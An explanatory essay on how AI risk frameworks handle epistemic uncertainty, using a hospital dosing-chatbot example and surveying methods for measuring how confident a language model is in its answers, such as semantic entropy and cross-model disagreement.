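A risk score combines the likelihood of a harm and its severity into a single rating. An organisation can reach the same score from strong evidence or from almost none, which is why critics say that AI risk frameworks give epistemic uncertainty too little weight. They are right about scores, and the problem grows when thousands of people use one model, because its unknown error rate affects all of them at once. But the frameworks do not ignore uncertainty, and the criticism does not imply that every poorly understood risk should be rated high.

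### Equal scores from unequal evidence

Many organisations score risks on a matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) reports that companies assessing AI rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. The hospital's adult and children's chatbots would fall in the same square of such a grid, even though the hospital checked 10,000 doses from one and only 50 from the other.

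Suppose the hospital considered every error rate equally plausible before the tests, and would withdraw any chatbot that gave wrong doses more than 5% of the time. After the tests, there is about a 27% chance that the children's chatbot is over that limit and practically no chance that the adult one is. The matrix would not show the risk that the hospital is using a chatbot it would withdraw if it knew the true error rate.

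The best-known criticism of matrices is Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Each square covers a wide range, so very different risks get the same rating.

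A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the hospital counts a likelihood above 5% as high and an injury that adds more than five days in hospital as severe. One fault affects 4% of patients and adds four days to each of their stays, an average of 0.16 days per patient. Another affects 6% and adds one day, an average of 0.06. The matrix rates the second fault higher because only its likelihood counts as high, although the first does more than twice as much harm. Such reversals are a particular danger when more frequent harms tend to be less severe. This pattern is quite common, and Eight to Late (2009) explains that a random ranking can then do better than the matrix.

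These faults would remain even if the hospital knew every likelihood exactly, so Cox's results support the claim about epistemic uncertainty only indirectly. A finer grid would reduce the faults, and multiplying exact figures would remove them. Neither change would distinguish the two chatbots, since both would still have a likelihood of 2%.

Scores can also hide ignorance. An assessor may choose 3 on a five-point scale because the risk is moderate or because they have no idea, and a manager who sees only the number cannot tell which. Eight to Late cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4.

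This problem is a central theme for the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven. In *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, Aven (2010) warns that the way analysts describe risk can hide important parts of it, and cites an argument that they commonly underestimate uncertainty. In Aven's view, a probability always depends on what the assessor knows, so a reader needs to know how strong that knowledge is. "2%, from 10,000 representative cases" and "2%, from 50 cases and a guess about newborns" are different descriptions of risk, despite sharing the same number.

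Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find the same weakness in guidance for the most advanced AI. They accept that scores make risks easier to compare and add up, but warn that scores can compress uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports. They report a lack of specific guidance on presenting estimates that are useful for decisions and still show the uncertainty and the different ways harm could occur. They also find that developers often omit the safety margins that the EU's code of practice requires. Because they reviewed documents and research, their paper is good evidence of a gap in guidance but little evidence of how much harm the gap causes.

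### Ignorance that every copy shares

The width of an interval matters more when an organisation uses the same model many times. If a chatbot has an error rate $p$ and nurses use it $n$ times, the variance of the number of errors is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{errors}) = n\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + n^2\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The first term is the effect of chance, which would remain even if the hospital knew the error rate. The second is the effect of not knowing the rate. It grows with the square of the number of uses, so in a large deployment it soon makes up most of the total.

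Compare a chatbot whose error rate the hospital knows to be 2% with one whose rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%.

| | Known rate of 2% | 0% or 4%, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in 1,000 uses | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 20.5 |
| Chance of more than 30 errors | About 1% | About 47% |
| Expected errors in 100,000 uses | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard deviation | 44 | 2,000 |

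With the known rate, the number of errors becomes more predictable as use grows. The standard deviation is 22% of the expected number after 1,000 uses and 2% after 100,000. With the unknown rate, it stays at about 100% however much the hospital uses the chatbot, because the chatbot will make either no errors or about twice the expected number.

A less extreme assumption than a rate of either 0% or 4% has a similar effect. If every rate between 0% and 4% were equally likely, the number of errors in 1,000 uses would have a standard deviation of about 12 and about a 23% chance of exceeding 30.

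Human staff usually spread this kind of risk. Suppose 1,000 nurses each work out one dose, and each nurse is independently equally likely to have a 0% or a 4% error rate. The careful and careless nurses balance out, so the total number of errors varies exactly as it would if every nurse had a known rate of 2%. A thousand nurses who consult one chatbot don't get this benefit, because a gap in its knowledge affects all of them, even if they work in ten different hospitals.

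A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear power station estimates how often accidents will happen and how they could unfold. Analysts usually estimate the failure rates of similar valves from the same data, so if the data give the wrong rate for one valve, they give the wrong rate for the others too. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) calls this effect the "state-of-knowledge correlation".

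The guidance gives an example in which a system fails only if two valves both fail to open. Each valve has an average failure probability of 0.0015. The analysts are unsure of the true probability, but it is the same for both valves, so the right calculation squares each possible value and then averages the squares. This gives 6 failures per million attempts. Multiplying the two averages treats the valves as independent and gives about 2.3 per million, which understates the average by a factor of 2.7. It also understates the variance by a factor of about 50.

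The hospital would make the same mistake if it used a second copy of its chatbot as a safety check and multiplied the two average error rates. Suppose a wrong dose gets through only if both copies are wrong, and their shared error rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%. Multiplying 2% by 2% gives an estimate that 0.04% of doses will be wrong and get through, but the correct average is 0.08%. Even that figure assumes the copies make errors independently, whereas models often repeat the same false answer, so the check would probably be weaker still. Uncertainty about the shared error rate therefore raises the *expected* number of errors that get through, as well as the spread.

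### How other fields report their uncertainty

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes two ways nuclear regulators deal with uncertainty. In a deterministic analysis, which requires no probabilities, engineers choose a severe accident, such as a break in a coolant pipe, assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and show that the reactor still avoids core damage. In a probabilistic analysis, they estimate the frequency of thousands of possible accidents as realistically as they can. The probabilistic method gained influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that engineers had struggled to predict with the deterministic method.

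Drouin and colleagues, writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divide the epistemic uncertainty in a probabilistic analysis into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as a valve's failure rate. Model uncertainty concerns choices on which experts have no consensus, and completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysts left out. An industry standard requires analysts to identify the first two. Under the NRC's guidance, they then determine which assumptions could push the result past the limit for acceptable risk and explain how they will deal with them.

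The NRC's limits mostly apply to a single number, the mean. Unlike the risk score, the mean reflects uncertainty, because analysts calculate it from the whole range of possible values, and a few high possibilities pull it up. In typical assessments it falls at around the 70th to 80th percentile. If the hospital again starts by assuming that all error rates are equally plausible, the mean is 2.0% for the adult chatbot and 3.8% for the children's. An NRC-style ranking would therefore put the children's chatbot first. This result depends on the starting assumption. If the hospital had good reason to think that the two chatbots were alike, both means would be close to 2%.

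The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires its scientists to analyse uncertainty. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains that every assessment must tell decision-makers the range of possible answers and how likely they are. The scientists put a number on the combined effect of as many sources of uncertainty as they can, and describe the remaining sources in words next to that number. An EFSA-style report on the children's chatbot would give the interval of 0.05% to 10.6% and state beside it that nobody had tested the chatbot on newborns.

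EFSA also separates two jobs that a risk score merges. Scientists describe the uncertainty, and officials decide what to do about it. An analyst who quietly raises a rating from amber to red because the evidence is limited has done both jobs, and officials may never learn that the rating reflects caution as well as danger.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while a rating such as "high confidence" depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. On the likelihood scale, with the same starting assumption as before, it would be "virtually certain" that the adult chatbot's error rate is below 5% and only "likely" that the children's chatbot's is.

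Fixed vocabulary has its own problems. In a 2009 study on communicating uncertainty in IPCC reports, cited by Eight to Late, Budescu, Broomell and Por found that people understood verbal descriptions of probability very differently, even when they had specific guidelines on what the words meant. A hospital that adopted the IPCC's words without the numbers might therefore gain little.

Banking used to be another strong example. From 2011, US regulators had guidance on the risks of relying on mathematical models. One version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, recommended reporting a range of outputs to avoid "spurious precision". It also suggested that banks could adjust a model to give more severe results or hold extra capital in case the model was wrong. A bank with too little data to validate a model before using it was supposed to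 tell the model's users and senior managers, and add other controls.

Regulators replaced this text on April 17, 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, omits the advice on ranges and extra capital. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a bank's chatbot. It keeps one relevant idea, that banks should assess the combined risk from models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. Anyone arguing that banks face stricter rules on uncertainty than AI deployers would now have to cite a superseded document.

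These fields show that organisations can routinely report uncertainty, even about rare events. They are weaker evidence that reporting it prevents harm. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, but those industries made many other improvements at the same time.

Unlike AI developers, nuclear engineers also start with a design in which each part has a known function, and with years of data on how parts fail. Touzet and colleagues attribute the deep epistemic uncertainty about advanced AI to missing historical data, limited access for outside researchers, and training methods that produce systems nobody designed piece by piece. A hospital that copied the NRC's method would get less reliable numbers, though it would also have more uncertainty to report.

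### Room for uncertainty

Defenders reply that the frameworks leave the treatment of uncertainty open on purpose, so that a two-person company and a national health service can both follow them. The frameworks also address uncertainty more fully than critics sometimes acknowledge. ISO's general standard recommends telling decision-makers how good the evidence is, and the EU's code requires a safety margin.

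This shows that frameworks don't ignore epistemic uncertainty, but an organisation may still be able to follow most of them, measure its uncertainty carefully and then leave it out when ranking its risks. EFSA's guidance shows that a framework can be flexible without allowing this omission. It covers both urgent requests that allow only days and studies that take years, and it lets EFSA's scientists choose almost any method, from a few sentences to a computer simulation, but they may not leave uncertainty out.

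EFSA writes rules for its own expert panels, while NIST writes for organisations that may not employ a statistician. But the minimum would take very little work. For the children's chatbot, it is one extra line that gives the number of doses checked and the interval, which free software can calculate.

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends the matrix on different grounds, arguing that it keeps a workshop on track, makes priorities more consistent, and encourages discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot grants that a matrix can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use it, but points out that even Cox did not call for abolishing matrices. Cox advised using them "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

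If a pharmacist mentions in the workshop that the children's figure comes from only 50 doses, everyone in the room can take that into account. This is a good reason to hold the workshop, but managers who later read "amber" in a spreadsheet won't have that information unless someone wrote it down. Researchers have done little to test whether risk matrices improve or harm decisions, so it is unknown how often this leads to a worse decision, and the claim that the frameworks cause bad decisions is plausible but unproven.

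### Whether expected harm is enough

A more radical defence is that a decision-maker may not need to know the uncertainty at all. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. Waiting for proof before adopting the better-looking treatment would leave patients worse off on average. On this view, a known error rate of 2% and an even chance of 0% or 4% are equally good, because both give an expected 20 errors in 1,000 uses.

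The argument is sound for someone who is risk-neutral, caring only about the average result, and who must choose immediately between fixed options. Some critics of AI frameworks reason similarly. Collman and colleagues want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, which is also a rule about expected values. They object that developers leave out part of the risk.

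However, a risk score is often a poor measure of expected harm. The 2% in the hospital's matrix is the share of errors in a sample, not the mean that an NRC analyst would calculate. For the children's chatbot, the two could differ by a factor of almost two. Where safety depends on several copies of a model not failing together, as with the second chatbot, an assessor who ignores uncertainty miscalculates the expected harm.

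Harm may also not be proportional to the number of errors. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists have time to correct 30 wrong doses in every 1,000, and any beyond that reach patients. If the error rate is known to be 2%, fewer than 0.1 wrong doses per 1,000 would reach patients on average. If the error rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, about 5 would. A risk-neutral hospital should care about this difference, although the average number of errors is 20 in both cases.

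*Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* argues that an expected value represents risk well if the actual outcome is likely to be close to it, which depends on whether the law of large numbers applies. That law requires many roughly independent events. A thousand uses of a model with the same unknown error rate are not independent, so the hospital's results could be far from the expected value even after years of use.

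The defence also assumes that the hospital cannot learn anything before it decides. Suppose nurses working without a chatbot get 3% of doses wrong. A chatbot with a known 2% error rate is better, and further testing would not change that. A chatbot with an even chance of a 0% or 4% error rate is also better on average, with 20 errors per 1,000 doses compared with the nurses' 30. But if the hospital first learned the true rate, it could keep the chatbot if the rate was 0% and go back to unaided nurses if it was 4%. It would then average 15 errors per 1,000 doses instead of 20.

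Checking 75 doses would take little work and would almost settle the question, because a chatbot with a 4% error rate has less than a 5% chance of getting them all right. The score doesn't show that these checks are worth making for one chatbot and pointless for the other.

Researchers in Claxton's own field recognise this. He co-wrote *Dangerous omissions* (2011), on the consequences of ignoring uncertainty in decisions. Expected harm can settle which option to choose today, but uncertainty determines whether to gather more evidence and how easy the choice should be to reverse. The defence therefore shows that a wide interval need not always change the immediate decision, but it does not justify leaving the interval out of the record.

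### False precision and the price of caution

A numerical risk estimate can hide how little is known. Aven cites the researcher Andrew Stirling, who considers it irrational and unscientific to use risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes. If nobody knows how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon, an estimate of "0.3% to 4%" may be just a guess that looks like knowledge.

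This is a good objection to demanding a precise probability for every danger, and to some of the figures that Collman and colleagues want developers to publish. But it applies even more strongly to a score without an interval, since "2%" implies more knowledge than "0.05% to 10.6%". Words can mislead too. EFSA prefers numbers where its scientists can justify them, because words such as "low" are ambiguous and can imply a judgement about what is acceptable.

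When historical data are scarce, a possible compromise is to estimate AI risks in broad bands of likelihood and severity, a proposal that Touzet and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues. Bands avoid unjustified precision, but they can still hide weak evidence, because an assessor may place a risk in the "1% to 10%" band after checking 10,000 cases or none.

An interval can be falsely precise. The range of 0.05% to 10.6% covers only the random variation from choosing 50 doses. It does not include the chance that the pharmacists marked some doses wrongly, or that next year's patients will need different drugs. EFSA reasonably addresses this by listing unquantified doubts next to the interval, although no list can include problems that nobody has thought of.

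Taking uncertainty into account can also lead to excessive caution. Suppose the hospital rejected any chatbot unless it was 95% confident that the chatbot's error rate was below 5%, the error rate of its unaided nurses on a difficult ward. Even a perfect chatbot would fail this test until it had got 59 doses right in a row. For a rare disease, the hospital might take years to find 59 cases, and meanwhile the nurses would keep giving some patients wrong doses.

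Regulators have come to worry about too much caution. When the NRC encouraged probabilistic methods in 1995, one of its aims was to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in its rules. The old bank guidance warned that too much caution could lead people to disregard a model's results or become an excuse for not improving the model. These problems are a strong argument against treating every unknown risk as high, but not against reporting the uncertainty. Reporting it also lets managers see when a rating is high only because there is little evidence.

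The FDIC's text adds that a number that looks cautious may not be. An extreme value from a distribution offers little protection if the distribution is wrong. If all 50 of the hospital's test doses were for older children, planning for an error rate of 10.6% could be needlessly strict for teenagers but too lenient for newborns.

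## Measuring how confident a model is in an answer

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to score how likely a model's answer is to be right. Asking the model for its confidence takes the least compute, but comparing several replies to the same question usually works better. Neither method reliably detects a mistake that the model makes every time. A few methods are designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty, either by comparing different models or by estimating how an answer would change if the model's weights changed slightly. On their own, these methods do not consistently predict errors better than scores that mix all kinds of uncertainty.

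### Two ways for a score to be good

A confidence score has good discrimination if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and good calibration if its numbers match the model's accuracy. A score can have either property without the other. Suppose three scoring methods rate the same ten doses from the hospital's chatbot, six of them right and four wrong.

| Dose | Right? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
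|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| 7 | No | 90% | 60% | 98% |
| 8 | No | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 9 | No | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | No | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Calibration error** | | 15 points | 0 points | 39 points |

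The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Under score A, the right answer scores higher in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24 = 17/24, or 0.71. Random scores would average 0.5.

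To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bands of confidence, usually ten, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. Score A gives 90% to five doses, of which 80% are right, and 60% to the other five, of which 40% are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, and the average is 15.

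Score B is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a pharmacist choose which doses to check. Score C would lead the pharmacist to all four errors, but it would badly mislead a nurse who read "98%" beside a wrong dose. With enough answers marked right or wrong, the hospital could recalibrate Score C. Recalibrating Score B would not help the pharmacist find the errors, because that score contains no information about which doses are wrong.

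### Token probabilities

The simplest confidence score is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. The software already computes these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation. However, the deployer needs access to them, and Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many commercial interfaces hide them.

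Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 100-token answer has an overall probability of only 37%. Averaging per token (using the geometric mean) removes this penalty but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the number of milligrams in a 50-token reply has a probability of 30% and every other token has 99%, the average is still 97%.

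Token probabilities can perform about as well as other methods on short answers. Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on models that had to answer without showing any working. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, the per-token average had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly ahead of methods that need much more computation. Token probabilities do much worse on long answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested twelve models that accept images and text, found that methods comparing the meaning of several replies had their largest lead over token-level scores on long, open-ended answers.

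### Asking the model

A deployer with no access to a model's probabilities can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, usually in the same reply as its answer. Wang and Zhang tested this method on four models with 500 questions from each of three sets, and found an average AUROC of 0.72 and a calibration error of 23 points. Converting phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers did slightly worse.

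Asking the model for several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 100%, raised the AUROC to 0.77 and cut the calibration error to 14 points. This probably helps because the model has to compare alternatives instead of judging one answer alone. Wang and Zhang warn that a stated number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge.

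A related method, P(True), gives the model its own answer, prompts it to judge whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. This requires token probabilities but not access to the weights.

Recent models vary widely in how far their stated confidence can be trusted:

- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the 90% to 100% band. It stated about 98% on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.
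- On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 12 to 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Among answers with the highest stated confidence, the error was under 1 point for GPT-5.2 but 12 for Gemini 3.1.
- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. Stating 50% every time would score 0.25.

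Developers can train models to express their confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised it for confident mistakes. After this training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence. A hospital that rents its model through an interface usually has to wait for the developer to train it this way.

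### Asking again

Software can also ask a model the same question five or ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how well the replies agree. The simplest score is the share of replies that match the main answer. Another is the average similarity between every pair of replies. Both scores need only the text of the replies, but they take several times as much computation as a single reply. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that comparing five extra replies takes 6 times as much computation, and comparing ten takes 11 times as much.

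The software can judge how similar replies are by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its general meaning and comparing the lists. But "give 50 mg" and "give 500 mg" are about the same subject in nearly the same words, so their lists can be similar. A better option is a small separate model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In Wang and Zhang's tests, the best methods of this kind had an average AUROC of about 0.78, one or two points higher than methods based on general similarity.

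### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is the best-known method based on repeated replies to the same question. It measures how spread out the replies are across meanings, ignoring differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, *Nature*, 2024) brought it to a wide audience.

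Suppose the hospital's software asks the chatbot ten times for the dose of an antibiotic. An inference model then checks the replies in pairs. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, two replies belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "500 mg twice a day" goes with "500 mg every twelve hours". The software turns the size of each group into a share $p_k$ and computes the entropy of the shares:

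$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

| Meaning | Replies | Share $p_k$ | $-p_k \ln p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg twice a day | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 500 mg three times a day | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 250 mg twice a day | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.80 |

The result is 0.80 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Ten replies with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30 nats. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded replies that all recommended the same dose would also give 2.30.

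This version counts replies and needs only text. Another version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its replies, so it also needs token probabilities.

Now suppose all ten replies recommend 500 mg twice a day. They form one group with a share of 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, the entropy is 0. This is true whether 500 mg is the right dose or a dangerous overdose, because the calculation compares the replies only with one another and not with a drug reference. It therefore can't distinguish a correct answer from an error the model repeats, and a thousand identical replies would still give 0. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a way to convert entropy to confidence that turns zero entropy into a confidence of 1, which would mark the overdose as certain.

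When Huang and colleagues resampled models' confident mistakes, they found that the models often repeated the same wrong answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar agreement score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The score's AUROC was 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely better than chance.

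Ten replies can also be too few to reveal a model's doubt. A model that recommends a different dose one time in ten has a 35% chance of giving the same dose in all ten replies. Entropy can overstate doubt when a question has several good answers. If a nurse asks for an antibiotic that would treat an infection, the chatbot might name four suitable drugs across ten replies, and the entropy would be high even though every reply was right.

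### Asking other models

Comparing a model's answers with another model's might expose errors that the first makes confidently. An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data but with some difference, such as their random starting weights. It provides the several plausible models that the entropy decomposition needs, but training them is far too expensive for almost any deployer.

Adapters reduce the computation needed. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged, most often with a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Ou and colleagues describe three ways to measure uncertainty with adapters. A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters and compares their predictions. Laplace-LoRA trains one adapter, then estimates which other adapter weights would fit the data about as well. BLoB learns a range of weights during training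 instead of a single set. The last two are Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about the weights as a probability distribution.

All three methods require the model's weights and additional training, and Ou and colleagues rate them as highly resource-intensive. The methods also vary only the adapter, so if the main model learned a wrong dose in pretraining and the adapter's training data did not mention that drug, every version may repeat the wrong dose.

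Hamidieh and colleagues avoid training altogether by comparing existing models from different developers. Their epistemic score is

$$\text{epistemic} = \underbrace{\text{similarity among the model's own replies}}_{\text{1 if they all agree}} - \underbrace{\text{similarity to other models' replies}}_{\text{averaged over the models}}.$$

Suppose the chatbot always recommends 500 mg. One of four other models always does too, and each of the other three always recommends something else. The similarity among the chatbot's own replies is 1 and their average similarity to the other models' replies is 0.25, so the epistemic score is 0.75. Semantic entropy would be 0 because the chatbot's own replies all agree.

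Adding this score to the ordinary agreement score gives what Hamidieh and colleagues call total uncertainty. Using total uncertainty raised the AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In tests on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The method needed no more replies than before, because it used two from each of five models instead of ten from one.

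Among the 5% of replies for which a model's repeated answers agreed most, the epistemic score was clearly higher for wrong replies than for right ones. The method is most useful here because repeated sampling misses these errors.

Disagreement between models is a poor sign of error on tasks with many good answers, such as summarising news, where the method helped least. The method also fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned it from the same web pages. On trivia questions, the epistemic score alone did worse than ordinary agreement, but combining the two worked best.

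### Reading the model's internals

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong, and it estimates the chance that a new answer is right. The probe adds almost no computation per answer, but it requires access to the activations and enough marked examples.

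A model's activations can contain signs of uncertainty that do not appear in its text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model's replies agreed on a wrong answer, so its semantic entropy was low, but its activations resembled those that go with uncertainty. The example comes from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and does not show how often this happens.

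*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) notes that probes often fail on subjects that differ from their training examples. Semantic entropy does not have this weakness, but a probe trained on adult doses might be unreliable on the children's ward, and the hospital would need marked examples of children's doses to find out.

The newest approach uses a model's weights without any extra training. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, ask how much the probability $p$ of an answer would change if training had ended with slightly different weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the actual weights and $g$ the gradient, a list of how fast $p$ changes as each weight changes. For other plausible weights $\theta$ near $\theta^*$,

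$$p(\theta) \approx p(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta-\theta^*), \quad\text{so}\quad \operatorname{Var}_\theta[p] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g.$$

$\Sigma$ describes how uncertain each weight is and how the weights vary together. Nobody can compute it exactly for a model with billions of weights, so the method assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. The epistemic score is then the squared length of the gradient, $\lVert g\rVert^2$. With two weights, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) would give a score of 0.25, and a gradient of (0.03, 0.04) would give 0.0025. The aleatoric score is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 50%. For an answer of several tokens, $p$ is the average probability per token.

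The assumption about the weights is false in detail, but estimating $\Sigma$ properly requires the original training data, which developers rarely release. When the researchers estimated it from substitute data on one topic, a small text classifier looked too certain about that topic. Treating all weights alike ranked the classifier's uncertainty more accurately than any single-topic estimate did.

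The method computes both scores with one forward and one backward pass through the model, which made it 46 to 107 times as fast as the alternatives in the same study. On TriviaQA, however, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, and the two scores combined had 0.61, against 0.69 for P(True). On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the combination did best, with 0.63, while P(True) fell to 0.55, plausibly because P(True) relies on the model to check its own answer, and that check fails when the model has learned the misconception.

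Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that results varied too much between models for anyone to rely on the scores for individual answers. The scores also have no natural scale. A classifier trained to predict errors from three models' scores did no better than chance on a fourth model.

### Head-to-head results

Wang and Zhang provide the most useful comparison for a deployer who can see only text. They tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The averages below cover three sets of questions with free-text answers: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage.

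| Method | Replies or prompts | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between arguments for and against the answer | Several | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates | 1 | 0.77 |
| Pairwise agreement | 5 | 0.78 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, averaged | 5 | 0.83 |
| Stated confidence under cautious and confident prompts | Several | 0.83 |

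Combining stated confidence with repeated replies works best here, and a single well-designed question does about as well as semantic entropy with a fraction of the computation. Pairwise agreement does slightly better than semantic entropy. This result has some independent support, since Ou and colleagues found that pairwise agreement was the best method overall for small open models.

A method can perform well on average and still fail badly in some cases. The method in the last row repeats a question under prompts that encourage different degrees of caution, then lowers the score if the model's answers or confidence change. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini answered 96% of questions correctly, but this method's calibration error was 44 points because the model reacted too strongly to the most cautious prompt.

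Results also depend on how researchers decide whether an answer is correct. Many studies used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A common rule counts an answer as right if its ROUGE score is at least 0.3. If the reference is "500 mg", the wrong answer "250 mg" counts as right because half the words match, which gives it a score of 0.5. A correct 30-word sentence containing "500 mg" counts as wrong because it scores about 0.13.

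*The Illusion of Progress* compared two ways of grading answers: ROUGE and a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. For the open model Mistral-7B on questions that people had typed into Google, a token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.85 under ROUGE and 0.58 under the judge. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.73, so switching to the judge reversed the ranking of the two methods. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the token-probability score's AUROC hardly changed.

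Part of the reason is that ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, so any score that tracks length looks like a good detector of errors. The study found that the length of an answer could predict errors about as well as semantic entropy. Human markers agreed much more with the judge than with ROUGE, but they marked only 200 answers, and the researchers had selected these to include many on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed.

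Even with the same method and the same set of questions, studies get very different results. These are the figures for semantic entropy on TriviaQA:

| Study | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Average of four models | 0.55 |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.70 |
| Wang and Zhang | GPT-5-mini | 0.71 |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Wang and Zhang | Qwen3-30B | 0.82 |
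| *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 |

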